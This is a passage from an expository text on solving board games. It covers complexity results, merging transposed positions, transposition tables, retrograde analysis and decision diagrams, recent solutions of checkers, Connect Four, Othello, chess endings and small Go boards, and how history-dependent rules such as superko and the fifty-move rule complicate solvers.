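These theorems all concern boards of growing size. Ordinary chess has a fixed number of positions, so a program with a complete table could look up the answer for any of them in the same short time. Complexity theory therefore counts 8 × 8 chess as solvable in constant time. The EXPTIME result shows that the time needed eventually outgrows every power of n, but not whether this makes any difference at n = 8. Checkers on large boards is also EXPTIME-complete, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team computed that the standard 8 × 8 game is a draw from its opening position.

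The theorems also cover arbitrary positions, including contrived ones that no sensible game would reach, and the starting position can be much easier to judge. In Hex, players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. Deciding who wins from a given position is PSPACE-complete, but John Nash proved that the first player can always win from the empty board, whatever its size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could fill any cell and then follow that strategy, since an extra cell never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't give the winning moves, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for finding them.

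Finally, a worst-case lower bound does not rule out easy cases. Fortnow notes that even if P and NP differ, existing programs may work well on the problems people care about. The theorems for board games also concern two players with opposed interests. With other payoffs, even equilibria in which players ignore the past can be hard to compute.

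## Merging histories that lead to the same position

In a game of fixed size, the most effective way to save work is to solve each position once instead of once for every history that reaches it. In tic-tac-toe, this cuts the work by a factor of about 100. A solver can safely merge histories only if the route to a position does not affect the best way to continue from it.

### When two histories count as one

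A solver can treat two histories h and h′ as one if three conditions hold:

1. The same player moves after both, or chance moves with the same probabilities.
2. The same continuations are open after both, and condition 1 also holds at every later point along them.
3. For each player, the payoffs of each continuation differ at most by a constant. If u(h, c) is the player's payoff when continuation c completes history h, then u(h, c) = u(h′, c) + k, with the same k for every c.

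The constant covers past gains and losses. Suppose that a player in the stick game must pay one coin for each turn on which they take two sticks, and that the winner receives three coins. The histories "one, two" and "two, one" both leave two sticks with the first player to move, but the second player has paid a coin in the first history and the first player has paid it in the second. Each player's final payoff therefore differs by one coin between the two histories, whatever moves follow. In either case, taking both sticks brings the first player two more coins and taking one brings nothing, so the best move is the same.

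If all histories that reach the same position meet the conditions, a finite game without hidden information has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in positional strategies. The proof also uses the fact that a position and a move together determine the next position, as they do on a board. Histories at the same position have the same continuations, so the longest possible remaining play is also the same. This allows a solver to go through the positions in order of remaining length, shortest first:

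1. At each position, take any one history h that reaches it. The moves already picked for later positions, together with the chance probabilities, determine what follows each available move a. Let r(a) be the resulting average payoff of the player to move.
2. Pick the move with the highest r(a). If several tie, pick one of them and use it whenever this position occurs.
3. Now take any other history h′ that reaches the position. The same move leads to the same next position, so the same continuations follow with the same probabilities. The player's payoff from a is therefore r(a) + k, with the same k for every a, and the picked move is best here too.

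So after every history, the player to move cannot gain by changing only that move. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, by the one-deviation property, and they depend only on the position. The solver compares the moves at each position only once, however many histories lead there.

The conditions are stricter than necessary for finding only the winner. The player to move loses from a heap of three sticks and from a heap of six, although the continuations differ. A solver can merge these heaps only after someone has discovered the rule about multiples of three, but it can check the three conditions against the rules of the game before solving anything.

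A chess position must record where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether each side may still castle and whether a pawn can be captured *en passant*, because all of these affect the available moves. The mathematician Joel David Hamkins uses the word "tactics" for strategies that depend only on the current position. In *The tactical variation of the fundamental theorem* (2025), he proves a version of the theorem on winning and drawing strategies that applies to tactics, provided that the board positions are rich enough.

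### Ties and attitudes to risk

The proof produces only one equilibrium. Suppose player 1 first decides whether to give player 2 a dollar. Player 2 then has a coupon, worth $3 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, and can hand it over or throw it away. The dollar changes each player's final payoff by a constant, so the solver may merge the two histories. In a positional equilibrium, player 2 treats the coupon the same way in both cases, so player 1 keeps the dollar and player 2 ends up with nothing. This excludes the equilibrium in which player 1 gives the dollar because player 2 hands over the coupon only after receiving it.

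But player 2 is indifferent about the coupon and could hand it over only if player 1 has paid. Player 1 then gets 3 − 1 = 2 from paying and 0 from not paying, and therefore pays. This is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because player 2 loses nothing by throwing the coupon away. Merging the histories removes this equilibrium, and player 2 earns nothing in any that remain. If no player is ever indifferent, merging removes no equilibria, because the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium and the proof shows that it is positional. In zero-sum games, merging preserves the value of the game even when there are ties.

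A player's attitude to risk can break condition 3. Suppose a player values a final total of s points at √s, so that extra points matter less the more the player already has. At the last move, the player can take 16 points for certain or accept an even chance of 36 points or none. With no points so far, the safe option is worth √16 = 4 and the gamble is worth (0 + 6)/2 = 3. With 64 points, the safe option is worth √80 ≈ 8.94 and the gamble is worth (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The board and the options are the same in both cases, but the best move depends on the total, so the state has to include the total.

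A player who wants the highest average score can ignore the points already scored when choosing a move. *Strongly Solving 2048₄ₓ₃* (Kaneko and Yamashita, 2025) uses this to solve a 4 × 3 version of 2048, a single-player game in which equal tiles merge and the player scores the value of each merged tile. After every move, a new 2 or 4 appears at random. The paper finds the best move in all 1,152,817,492,752 reachable states. A state consists only of the tiles on the board, and its value is the average score still to come.

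This table would be too small for a player with the square-root preference. A tile of value 2^n built entirely from 2s has earned (n − 1) × 2^n points, and each 4 that appeared ready-made reduces that total by 4. The score therefore depends on both the board and how many 4s have appeared. If the tiles add up to 2,000, the number of 4s that have appeared can be anything up to 500, so a single board could require about 500 entries.

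Some risk-averse players don't need the total. If a player values s points at −e^(−as) for some positive a, already having s points multiplies the value of every continuation by the same positive number, e^(−as), so the ranking of continuations doesn't change. Condition 3 can therefore allow a positive factor as well as an added constant.

### Tables of solved positions

The simplest way to merge histories is to add a table, called a *transposition table*, to an ordinary search. The program looks up each position it reaches in the table. If the position is there, the program uses the stored result. If not, it solves the positions one move ahead in the same way, picks the best move, and stores the result. The drawback is that the table takes up memory.

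If the table fills up, the program can overwrite old entries. This takes extra time but doesn't affect the answer, since the program can solve any position whose entry was overwritten again. Böck, for example, used a table of 2^28 entries (about 268 million) and always overwrote the old entry when two positions needed the same slot.

To save space, many programs store a short fingerprint instead of the full position. If two positions share a fingerprint, the program could mistake one for the other and produce a wrong answer. Kharma and Schintke's Go solver checked two independent 64-bit fingerprints where it relied on them, and they put the chance that such an error made any of their published values wrong at no more than 2 × 10^−16.

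A program can also merge symmetric positions. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board changes the names of the moves but not the result, so storing one version of each board reduces the 5,478 positions to 765. Connect Four has only left-right symmetry, which at most halves the number of positions. In zero-sum games, a program can record results from the point of view of the player to move, so that a position and its copy with the colours swapped share one entry.

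Treating identical pieces as interchangeable also reduces the number of positions. A chess ending with six white knights has 6! = 720 times fewer positions than it would if the knights were distinct. But such reductions are mostly by small factors, and the number of positions still grows exponentially with the size of the board.

### Retrograde analysis

A forward search runs into trouble when play can go round in circles, as it can in chess endings. *Retrograde analysis* starts from the final positions and takes moves back. Richard Bellman proposed solving chess and checkers endings backward in 1965, and Ken Thompson later used the method to build tables of chess endings. For a game in which the last player able to move wins, it works as follows:

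1. Label every position without a legal move as lost for the player to move. For every other position, write down how many moves it has.
2. For each newly lost position, take back one move in every possible way. Each position reached like this is won, because the player there can move to the lost one.
3. For each newly won position, again take back one move in every possible way, and subtract 1 from the count of each position reached. If a count falls to zero, every move from that position hands the opponent a win, so label it lost.
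4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new labels appear. All remaining positions are draws.

Suppose two players take turns moving a single token along arrows between five points. T has no arrows out. A has an arrow to T, B has one to A, and E has one to F. F has arrows to both E and A. The program labels T lost, then A won. B's only move leads to A, so B is lost. F also has a move to A, which lowers its count from 2 to 1, and the program stops with E and F unlabeled.

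E and F remain unlabelled and are draws. A player at F would lose by moving to A but can move to E instead, and the player at E can only move back to F. In general, a position without a label has no move to a lost position, or step 2 would have labelled it won, and it has at least one move to another position without a label, or step 3 would have labelled it lost. Either player can therefore stay among these positions until the opponent leaves them, and the opponent can leave only by moving to a position that is won for the other player.

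The method examines each move between positions once, so its running time is proportional to the number of moves, even though the game tree in this example is infinite. *Conway games, algebraically and coalgebraically* (2011) shows that when endless play counts as a draw, a player who has a winning or non-losing strategy also has a positional one, which depends only on the current position. The number of positions also limits how long a win can take. *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026), which applies retrograde analysis to database queries, proves that the stage at which a position gets its label is smaller than the number of positions.

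Large games have too many positions for a computer's working memory, so programmers split them into layers. A capture in chess or checkers can never be undone, so a program can solve all positions with five pieces before it starts on six. Kaneko and Yamashita split 2048 on a 4 × 3 board by the sum of the tiles, which rises by 2 or 4 each turn. The largest layer has about 298 million states, and the whole computation took a few days on a personal computer.

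### Storing whole sets of positions

Connect Four has 4.5 trillion positions. Böck's program represented whole sets of them as *binary decision diagrams* instead of handling each position separately. Such a diagram describes a set of bit strings of a fixed length. To check whether a string is in the set, you start at the top and follow one of two arrows at each point, depending on whether the next bit is 0 or 1. The path ends at "yes" if the string is in the set and at "no" if it isn't.

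The diagram is small when many beginnings of strings have the same possible endings. For example, 2^49 strings of 50 bits, or about 5.6 × 10^14, contain an even number of ones. After reading any number of bits, all that matters is whether the count of ones so far is even or odd, so the diagram needs 99 points, one for the first bit and two for each of the others. This is the same idea as merging histories, applied to the description of a position instead of the moves that led to it.

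Böck encoded each Connect Four position in 50 bits, seven for each of the seven columns and one for whose turn it is. In each column, the highest 1 marks the lowest free cell, and the bits below it show whose discs occupy the cells underneath. The usual encoding takes 85 bits, two for each cell and one for whose turn it is. A single diagram representing all 4.5 trillion positions has about 60 million nodes with the shorter encoding and 95 million with the usual one.

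The program then solved the game in two passes. In the forward pass, it computed the set of all positions after one disc, then after two, and so on up to 42, applying the rules to an entire set at once. In the backward pass, it split each set into won, drawn and lost positions. Unfinished positions with a move into the lost set of the next layer are won. Of the rest, those with a move into the drawn set are drawn, and all others are lost. The program didn't have to save the drawn sets, because any position that is neither won nor lost must be drawn.

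Decision diagrams can still be large. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann proved that with the usual description, the diagrams for Connect Four grow exponentially with the smaller side of the board. An earlier method that combined diagrams with ordinary search would have taken an estimated 93 days on a machine with 192 gigabytes of memory, while Böck's took 47 hours with 128 gigabytes. A search that uses his finished table takes 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player wins on the 41st disc by starting in the centre, compared with 128 seconds without the table.

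### Solving a game from the start or from everywhere

A game is *ultra-weakly* solved when somebody has proved the result from the starting position, even if nobody has found a strategy that achieves it. Hex on large boards is an example. A game is *weakly* solved when we know a practical strategy that secures this result from the start, and *strongly* solved when we know the result from every position that can arise.

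Connect Four is strongly solved. A strong solution can also be a program that computes the best move on demand, without a stored table. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) describes such a program for a small two-player game with 15,765,750 possible deals. The program finds the best move in any position in about 0.4 milliseconds, so a database would be of little use.

Weak solutions take much less work, because a proof that one player can get a certain result has to cover every move by the opponent but only one move by that player at each position. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) combined this kind of proof with retrograde analysis. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The team computed the results of all 39 trillion positions with at most ten pieces, layer by layer, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes, or 154 positions per byte. The tables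 for up to eight pieces had taken seven years, from 1989 to 1996, but on new computers in 2001 the same work took a month.

A second program searched forward from the opening until it reached the tables. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly and lines of play soon reach the tables. The search covered only about 10^14 positions and proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The team stored just the top of the proof, about 10 million positions, and the program recomputes the rest when needed, in roughly two minutes per search. The proof covers only what is necessary for the draw, so the stored proof may not include the way to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake.

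Othello has about 10^28 positions, and Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is a draw without any endgame tables. Takizawa's method relied on guessing results first and proving them afterwards:

1. List the positions after ten moves, when 50 squares are empty. There are 2,958,551, counting symmetric ones once and leaving out those without a legal move.
2. Let the Othello program Edax estimate the result of each in ten seconds, with longer runs for the close ones.
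3. Choose 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw.
4. Trace each of these forward to positions with 36 empty squares, and solve as many of those exactly as the proof requires. If a result contradicts an estimate, add further positions and continue.

All 2,587 estimates were correct. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions to do this. Takizawa calls the result barely a weak solution because the program must solve positions with 36 or fewer empty squares during play, and some of them take a lot of computing.

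Like the checkers program, Takizawa's never loses but may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. He proposed the term *semi-strong* for a solution that always finds the best move, even after the opponent has made a mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) gives such a solution for Othello on a 6 × 6 board.

| Game | Positions | Result | Solved from | Work and storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, 7 × 6 | 4.5 × 10^12 | first player wins | every position | 47 hours on one core, 89.6 GB |
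| Checkers, 8 × 8 | 5 × 10^20 | draw | the start | about 10^14 positions searched, 237 GB of endgame tables |
| Othello, 8 × 8 | about 10^28 | draw | the start | 1.5 × 10^18 positions searched |
| Chess, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | differs by position | every position of this kind | five months, 18.4 TB for all tables up to seven pieces |
| Chess, eight pieces with opposing pawns | 5.0 × 10^14 | differs by position | nearly every position of this kind | 63 TiB |
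| Go, 5 × 6 | at most 3^30 ≈ 2 × 10^14 | Black wins by 4 points | the start | about 19 hours on 192 threads |

### Chess endings and other recent solutions

Chess is strongly solved for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that Bojun Guo computed the seven-piece tables in five months with a program by Ronald de Man. They cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions at about 0.35 bits per position. In one of them, White can force a winning capture, but Black can delay it for 1,034 single moves. The basic tables ignore how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for chess's 50-move rule, so Guo also computed a second set that measures the distance to the next such move.

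An eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90, to 3.8 × 10^16. Lichess' February 2026 announcement, *Op1*, describes tables for 1.3% of them. These are positions with at least one white and one black pawn facing each other on the same file, except for very lopsided ones. Neither pawn can promote without a capture. A capture leads to a seven-piece position, which the older tables cover, and any other move leaves the pawns facing each other. Marc Bourzutschky could therefore solve this subset without solving the other 98.7%. About half of the eight-piece endings that players reach on Lichess belong to it.

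A program that builds the full set of eight-piece tables has to finish the endings without pawns first, then those with one pawn, then two, because promoting a pawn to a queen, rook, bishop or knight leads to an ending with one pawn fewer. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (May 2026), de Man, posting as syzygy, published a program that can do this on a well-equipped home computer. He built two of the 2,520 tables, one of which, four knights against two rooks, took under six hours. He estimates about twelve days for the largest tables without pawns and perhaps a month for the largest with one pawn. The complete set would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and he sees storing and distributing it as the main problem.

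*The square achievement game on n × n boards* (October 2026) gives a weak solution on a 5 × 5 grid, proving that the first player wins when each player tries to be the first to complete a square. The winning strategy comes from a full solution of 179 million positions, and a formally verified program checked it against every possible reply.

Kharma and Schintke solved 23 small Go boards for the first time under a ban on repeated positions, eleven of which nobody had solved under any rules. The largest have 30 points. Under such a ban, a result stored for one history isn't always valid for another that reaches the same position, so their solver has to check before each reuse. On a 3 × 7 board, reusing results only between histories with exactly the same set of earlier positions would have increased the work almost 6,000-fold.

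### Why chess and Go remain out of reach

Chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 positions. At 0.35 bits each, a complete table would fill about 10^30 drives of 20 terabytes. No plausible improvement in compression would make a strong solution by listing positions feasible.

A weak solution would require searching far fewer positions, but probably still too many. In both checkers and Othello, the search covered roughly N^(2/3) positions, where N is the number of positions in the game. For chess this would be about 6 × 10^29. A million processor cores, each as fast as those in Takizawa's Othello search, would take about 500 million years to search them. Two games are not enough to establish a rule, but even if the estimate were a million times too high, the search would take 500 years. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology. Takizawa thinks it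 might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

Go is much further from being solved, with 2.1 × 10^170 positions on the full 361-point board. Kharma and Schintke found that the work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. They estimate that 6 × 6 Go would take at least 10^14 search steps, or about 50 days on their 192-thread machine. At the same rate of growth, 7 × 7 Go would take that machine between about 3,000 and 400,000 years.

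Merging histories doesn't help with this, because there are still too many positions. A solution would need a single argument that covers enormous sets of positions, as the rule about multiples of three does for the stick game. Such arguments exist for some other games. In Treblecross, two players take turns placing tokens on a row of squares without making three in a row, and whoever cannot move loses. *A Finite Automaton Approach to Combinatorial Games* (2026) describes a proof that the second player wins on an empty row exactly when its length ends in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 9. The proof examines only a special class of positions and shows that one player can always keep the game inside it. Nobody has found a comparable class for chess or for Go on the full board.

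## Rules that make the past matter

A position can replace a history only if it includes everything that the rules refer to. Some rules refer to earlier moves, so a solver must add information about those moves to the position. Depending on the rule, this may be a single number or the whole sequence of moves.

### Variants of the stick game

Suppose players may not copy the opponent's last move. If they could take only one or two sticks, this rule would leave no choices after the opening, so let them take one, two or three. A player who cannot move loses. With one stick left, the player to move wins by taking it if the opponent has just taken two or three. If the opponent has just taken one, the player has no legal move and loses. The result now depends on the last move as well as the heap size, and these two are enough to determine it because they fix every legal continuation.

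| Sticks left | Opponent just took one | Opponent just took two | Opponent just took three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loses | wins | wins |
| 2 | wins | wins | wins |
| 3 | wins | wins | loses |
| 4 | loses | loses | loses |
| 5 | loses | wins | wins |

The table gives the result for the player to move. The rows repeat every four sticks, so five sticks give the same results as one. The first player wins from five sticks by taking one, because a player facing four sticks loses whatever the last move was. A game that starts with 100 sticks has at most 298 combinations of heap size and last move, but about 6 × 10^15 histories.

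A quota can make the winner depend on how the players reached a given heap. In the earlier game, players took one or two sticks from a heap of five. Now each player may take two only once. The histories "two" and "one, one" both leave three sticks, and without the quota the player to move then loses. With the quota, the player to move wins after "two" by taking one stick, because the opponent has used up the quota and can only take one, which leaves the last stick. After "one, one", both players still have their quota and the player to move loses as before. The second player therefore wins whichever way the first player opens.

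Here the solver has to track two counters along with the heap size, one for each player's remaining twos. With 100 sticks and a quota of ten each, there are 101 × 11 × 11 = 12,221 combinations. The order in which the players used their twos doesn't matter, so the number of states stays small. But each additional counter multiplies the number of states, so the total can grow exponentially with the number of quotas.

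At the other extreme, a table could list the winner of every complete play. The five-stick game has eight complete plays, so there are 2^8 = 256 such tables. A solver can merge two histories only if the table gives the same winner for every way of finishing the game. With ten sticks left there are 89 ways to finish, so if each entry were set by a coin toss, two histories would agree on all of them with probability 1 in 2^89. Merging is therefore likely to be possible only near the end, and the solver has to read the table entries to find out where.

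In this game the rules are as long as the list of complete plays, so backward induction is still fast relative to the length of the rules. A similar game with short rules can be made from a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns any string of bits into a number that looks random. Cryptographers design it so that nobody can predict the number without computing it. Two players take turns choosing a 0 or a 1 until each has chosen 64 bits, and the hash of the 128 bits decides who wins. There are 2^128 complete plays, about 3.4 × 10^38, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. A winning strategy has to cover every choice by the opponent, so even a program that always guessed the right move for the winner would have to check 2^64 plays, taking 585 years. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but a shortcut would have to exploit a pattern in the hash.

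It is much easier to work out who probably has a winning strategy. Suppose each complete play is a win for the first player with probability p, independently of the others. The second player chooses the last bit, so just before that choice the first player has a guaranteed win only if both possible bits give the first player a win, which has probability p². One move earlier, the first player needs only one of two such situations to be a win, which has probability 1 − (1 − p²)². For p = 0.5 this is about 0.44. Repeating this for earlier pairs of moves gives about 0.02 after five pairs and one in a million after seven. With a fair hash, the second player therefore almost certainly has a winning strategy from the start, but neither player can find it until about 40 moves remain, when searching the rest takes about 18 minutes.

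The chances stay the same from one pair of moves to the next only if p = 1 − (1 − p²)², whose solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The first player almost certainly has a winning strategy if p is noticeably higher than this, and the second player almost certainly does if p is noticeably lower.

### What the rules of chess add

Four rules of chess depend on the past. A player may castle, moving the king and a rook together, only if neither has moved before. A pawn may capture *en passant* only immediately after an enemy pawn has passed it with a double step. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A player can also claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, even if the occurrences are far apart. Under Article 9 of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) rules, two positions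 are the same if the same player is to move, the same kinds of pieces occupy the same squares, and both players' pieces have the same possible moves.

| Rule | Information to add to the board | Largest number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Castling | which rooks each king may still castle with | 16 |
| En passant | the file of the pawn that can be captured, if any | 9 |
| Fifty-move rule | single moves since the last capture or pawn move | 100 |
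| Threefold repetition | how often each position has occurred since then | astronomical |

Castling and *en passant* add little to the number of states, and the position in the previous section already includes them. A counter for the fifty-move rule multiplies the number of states by up to 100. Threefold repetition adds far more, because the state must record how often each earlier position has occurred. This record can be cleared after a capture or a pawn move, since no earlier position can then recur. Even so, if just 100 positions could have occurred since then, each of them not at all, once or twice, there would be up to 3^100 ≈ 5 × 10^47 possible records, which is more than the number of legal chess positions.

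Other rules against endless play would need different records. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* describes a proposal to declare a draw when any sequence of moves occurs three times in a row. A solver applying it would need to know the order of earlier moves, while threefold repetition requires only the number of times each position has occurred. The proposal would not have made chess finite. In 1938, the mathematician Marston Morse found a way to combine two short sequences of moves so that play continues forever without triggering the rule.

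### Does the player have to remember?

Two questions about such rules have to be answered separately. One is whether the value of a position depends on how play reached it. The other is whether a player needs to remember that history to play well.

In the earlier game with positions S, A, B and X, the value of X depends on the route taken to it, but the winner needs no memory. The first player wins from S with the positional strategy "from S move to B, and from X move to A". This strategy never leads to X through A, the route that makes X a lost position.

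A player may need to remember the past even when it doesn't affect whether a position is winning. Suppose one player moves a token back and forth between a centre and two side points, left and right, and wins by visiting both sides infinitely often. The centre is winning whatever has happened so far. But a positional strategy that doesn't randomise always moves from the centre to the same side, so it loses. To win without randomising, the player has to remember which side the token visited last.

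In chess, the value of a position can depend on the moves that led to it. With king and queen against a lone king, White can force checkmate within ten moves. White wins if a pawn has just become the queen, but if each side has made 49 moves since the last capture or pawn move, Black can usually claim a draw before checkmate. A solver must therefore track this move count to find the value after every history.

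Nevertheless, Hamkins (2025), in *Tactics versus strategies*, concludes that players don't need this information to choose their moves. Either one player has a positional winning strategy or both have positional drawing strategies, and neither kind requires any information about threefold repetition or the fifty-move rule. The reason can be sketched as follows, if the two drawing rules end the game automatically and the position includes the rights to castle and to capture *en passant*:

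1. Leave out threefold repetition for now. For each position from which White can force a win with the fifty-move counter at zero, let c be the highest counter reading at which White can still do so.
2. In that position, always play a move that wins at reading c. The same move also wins at every lower reading, because White then has more time before the draw. White therefore doesn't need to know the reading.
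3. Now bring back threefold repetition. If a position occurred twice while White followed this strategy, Black could give the same replies again, and White, whose moves depend only on the position, would go round the same loop until the fifty-move rule ended the game. But the strategy wins, so no position occurs twice and the repetition rule never applies.

The third step also implies that threefold repetition cannot save a player who would lose from the start without it. A defender who can draw can therefore do so with a similar strategy. If some capture or pawn move leads to a position that the opponent cannot win with the counter at zero, the defender plays it. Otherwise, the defender picks the move that minimizes the highest counter value at which the opponent can still win.

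The argument covers players who follow such a strategy from the beginning. A player who has let some positions occur twice may have to remember them, because the usual winning line could reach one of them a third time and allow a draw. In tournaments, players must also claim these draws, which requires a record of the game.

In the 1920s, according to Schwalbe and Walker, the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár distinguished tactics that depend only on the position from tactics that depend on the whole history. Zermelo had reasoned that a player who wins after a position occurs twice could have made the later moves at the first occurrence. Dénes König objected that the opponent might reply differently the first time. Kalmár filled the gap by proving that a player who can force a win can do so with a positional tactic and without any position occurring twice, even in games with infinitely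 many positions. His games had no rules about repetition, so the proof doesn't cover chess with its drawing rules.

### Stored results that are wrong on another route

Even when the players don't need to remember the route to a position, a program that searches the game may have to. It can get a wrong answer if it reuses a transposition-table result that depended on the route. Programmers call this the *graph history interaction* problem. *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2004) illustrates it with a small game in which an attacker has to force a win and any repeated position counts as a loss for the attacker, as in checkmating puzzles.

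The attacker moves from A to B or C. From B, the defender can move to D, where the attacker loses, or to E. From E, the attacker can move to G and win, or to H. From C, play must continue through F to H, and from H the defender can move only to E. A program might search as follows:

1. It follows A, B, E, H. The only move from H leads back to E, so it stores H as lost for the attacker.
2. It examines D and stores B as lost too, because the defender can move there.
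3. It follows A, C, F and reaches H again. It finds the stored loss and concludes that C is lost, and therefore A as well.

The conclusion is wrong. On the route through C, E has not yet occurred. The defender has to move from H to E, and the attacker moves to G and wins.

If the rules forbid a player to repeat a position, the errors can turn wins into losses or losses into wins. Storing a separate result for every route is safe but takes much more computation. Kishimoto and Müller (2005), in *A solution to the GHI problem for depth-first proof-number search*, report that it made the search for a solution of 4 × 4 Go over 1,000 times larger. According to their review of earlier work, Andrew Palay described the problem in 1983 and proposed a remedy, but didn't implement it because the problem rarely arose in his tests.

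Their own remedy has four parts:

- If a proof involves no repetition, the program stores it with the position and reuses it on every route.
- If a proof does involve a repetition, the program stores it together with a 64-bit signature of the route.
- When play reaches the position by a different route, the program replays the stored winning moves against every reply that is now possible. If they still win, it accepts the result. Otherwise it searches the position again. Replaying takes much less work than a new search because the program already has a candidate move at each of the winner's turns.
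- The program shares estimates for unsolved positions between all routes, since they affect only the order of the search.

The correctness proof assumes that the table keeps every proven result. The remedy was tested on 140 Go problems and 200 checkers positions with two search methods. In Go, programs that ignored the problem gave the right answers, but two of their proofs were invalid with one method and three with the other. In checkers, one such program solved 144 positions, but 18 of its proofs were wrong. With the remedy, it solved 143 correctly. On the 138 checkers positions that every compared program solved, the remedy found 87,181 wrong table entries. The remedy added little work. In Go, the search examined between 1.5% fewer and 2.5% more positions than without it.

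### Reusing proofs in Go

Larger proofs take longer to replay. Kharma and Schintke found a faster test for Go under *positional superko*, which bans repeating a board position regardless of who moves next. Passing is always allowed, and the game ends after two passes in a row.

Suppose the program has proved on one route that a player wins from some position, and now reaches the same position on another route. According to their theorem, the proof remains valid if three conditions hold:

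1. None of the boards that the winner creates in the proof has already occurred on the new route. Otherwise superko would forbid one of the winner's moves.
2. Every earlier board that made one of the loser's moves illegal on the old route has also occurred on the new one. Otherwise the loser would have an extra move that the proof doesn't answer.
3. No stone of the winner has been captured on the new route at a point that the program counted as the winner's safe territory without playing the game out. Otherwise superko might stop the winner from capturing intruders there.

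The boards that the loser creates don't matter, because if one of them has already occurred on the new route, the loser has one move fewer and the winner's answers to the remaining moves still work.

The game with S, A, B and X illustrates the first two conditions. After S, B, X, the first player wins by moving to A. This proof fails after S, A, X, because the first player would have to repeat A. The proof that the second player wins after S, A, X relies on A being forbidden, so it fails after S, B, X, where A has not occurred and the first player can move there.

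The program stores only a summary of the winner's boards, consisting of the stones common to all of them, the smallest number of stones on any of them, and a *Bloom filter*, a short bit string that can wrongly report that a board is in the set but never misses one that is. It compares each earlier board on the new route with this summary, so the time depends on the length of the route, not the size of the proof. A false alarm causes some extra search but cannot produce a wrong result. If a proof relies on an earlier board making a loser's move illegal, the program reuses the proof only when exactly the same set of boards has occurred.

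On the 3 × 7 board, this test cut the solver's search from 664 billion steps to 112 million, an almost 6,000-fold saving. The solver found the same value with and without the test, a win for Black by all 21 points.

The theorem helps less when players keep capturing and recapturing, as they do on boards with a single row, because almost every proof then depends on the moves that led to the position. Black's proof on the 1 × 12 board took 1.5 billion search steps, about as many as on the 2 × 12 board, which has twice as many points. The solver visited only about 163,000 distinct nodes, but it visited each one about 9,400 times on average.

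Under superko, the solver also can't skip moves that look pointless. An *eye* is an empty space enclosed by a player's own stones. Under the simpler ko rule, filling one's own single-point eye never helps. In a winning line on the 1 × 12 board, Black fills such an eye on move 31, and White captures three stones. The sacrifice changes which boards can recur later, and Black would not win without it.

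### The 4 × 7 board

On most boards, superko gives the same result as simpler rules. Kharma and Schintke report exceptions on the 2 × 2 board, where the difference was already known, and the 4 × 7 board. In 2009, Erik van der Werf and Mark Winands computed that Black captures everything on the 4 × 7 board and wins by 28 points. In their rules, a pass lifts a ban on retaking a ko, and the game continues after two passes if there has just been a ko capture. Under positional superko, Black wins by only 12 points.

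Kharma and Schintke found where the two solutions diverge by replaying the 31 moves that van der Werf and Winands had published as best play. All of them are legal under superko, and Black still wins all 28 points at the end. Working backwards with their solver, they found that Black can force this result after move 26 but not after move 25.

Black's 25th move is at A3 (letters mark columns from the left, and numbers mark rows from the bottom). In the published line, White replies at A2, which loses everything under either set of rules. Under superko, White should play G2 or C1, and Black then wins by only 3 points. Since Black can win by 12 points from the empty board, Black must also have made a mistake earlier in the line.

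After G2, Black would naturally attack at B1, White would reply at C1, and Black would play A2. White then captures a stone by playing A1. Black would like to capture back at B1, but superko forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board. Placing a stone anywhere else would leave Black's own group one move from capture, so Black passes. White passes too, and the game ends with White's group still on the board. Under the older rules, Black's pass would lift the ban and the game would not yet be over, so Black could capture back and then take the whole group. Under superko, Black does better by playing A2 immediately, which leads to a *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other.

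The difference therefore comes from the rules about passing, not from an error in either program. Each proof in this chain took at most a quarter of a million search steps, and the published solver can rerun them all in under 20 seconds.

### Why 6 × 6 is much harder

Kharma and Schintke's estimate of 50 days for 6 × 6 Go is near the lower end of what their results imply. Their two proofs for the 5 × 6 board took about 1.6 × 10^12 search steps together, and at the rate of growth they found, the six extra points of the 6 × 6 board would multiply this by 100 to 1,000. At the upper end, the same machine would need about two years. They could split the work by Black's first move across several machines, as is possible for 5 × 6, but this would not reduce the total computation. The solver would also need longer position keys, because 64 bits can identify every position exactly only on boards of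 up to 30 points.

The authors consider 6 × 6 out of reach without a qualitative advance. Their solver already uses a simple learned model to estimate which side is winning and choose what to search first, which reduced the work by a factor of 4.7 on their test positions. They expect a stronger model to reduce it considerably more. The model affects only the order of the search, so a bad estimate wastes time but cannot make a proof wrong.

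## Looking part of the way ahead and estimating the rest

Most game-playing programs rely on estimates more than Kharma and Schintke's Go solver does. They search a limited number of moves ahead, estimate the value of each position where the search stops, and run backward induction on this small tree as if the estimates were final results. This reduction is approximate because one number replaces everything that could happen after each of those positions.

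### Shannon's evaluation function

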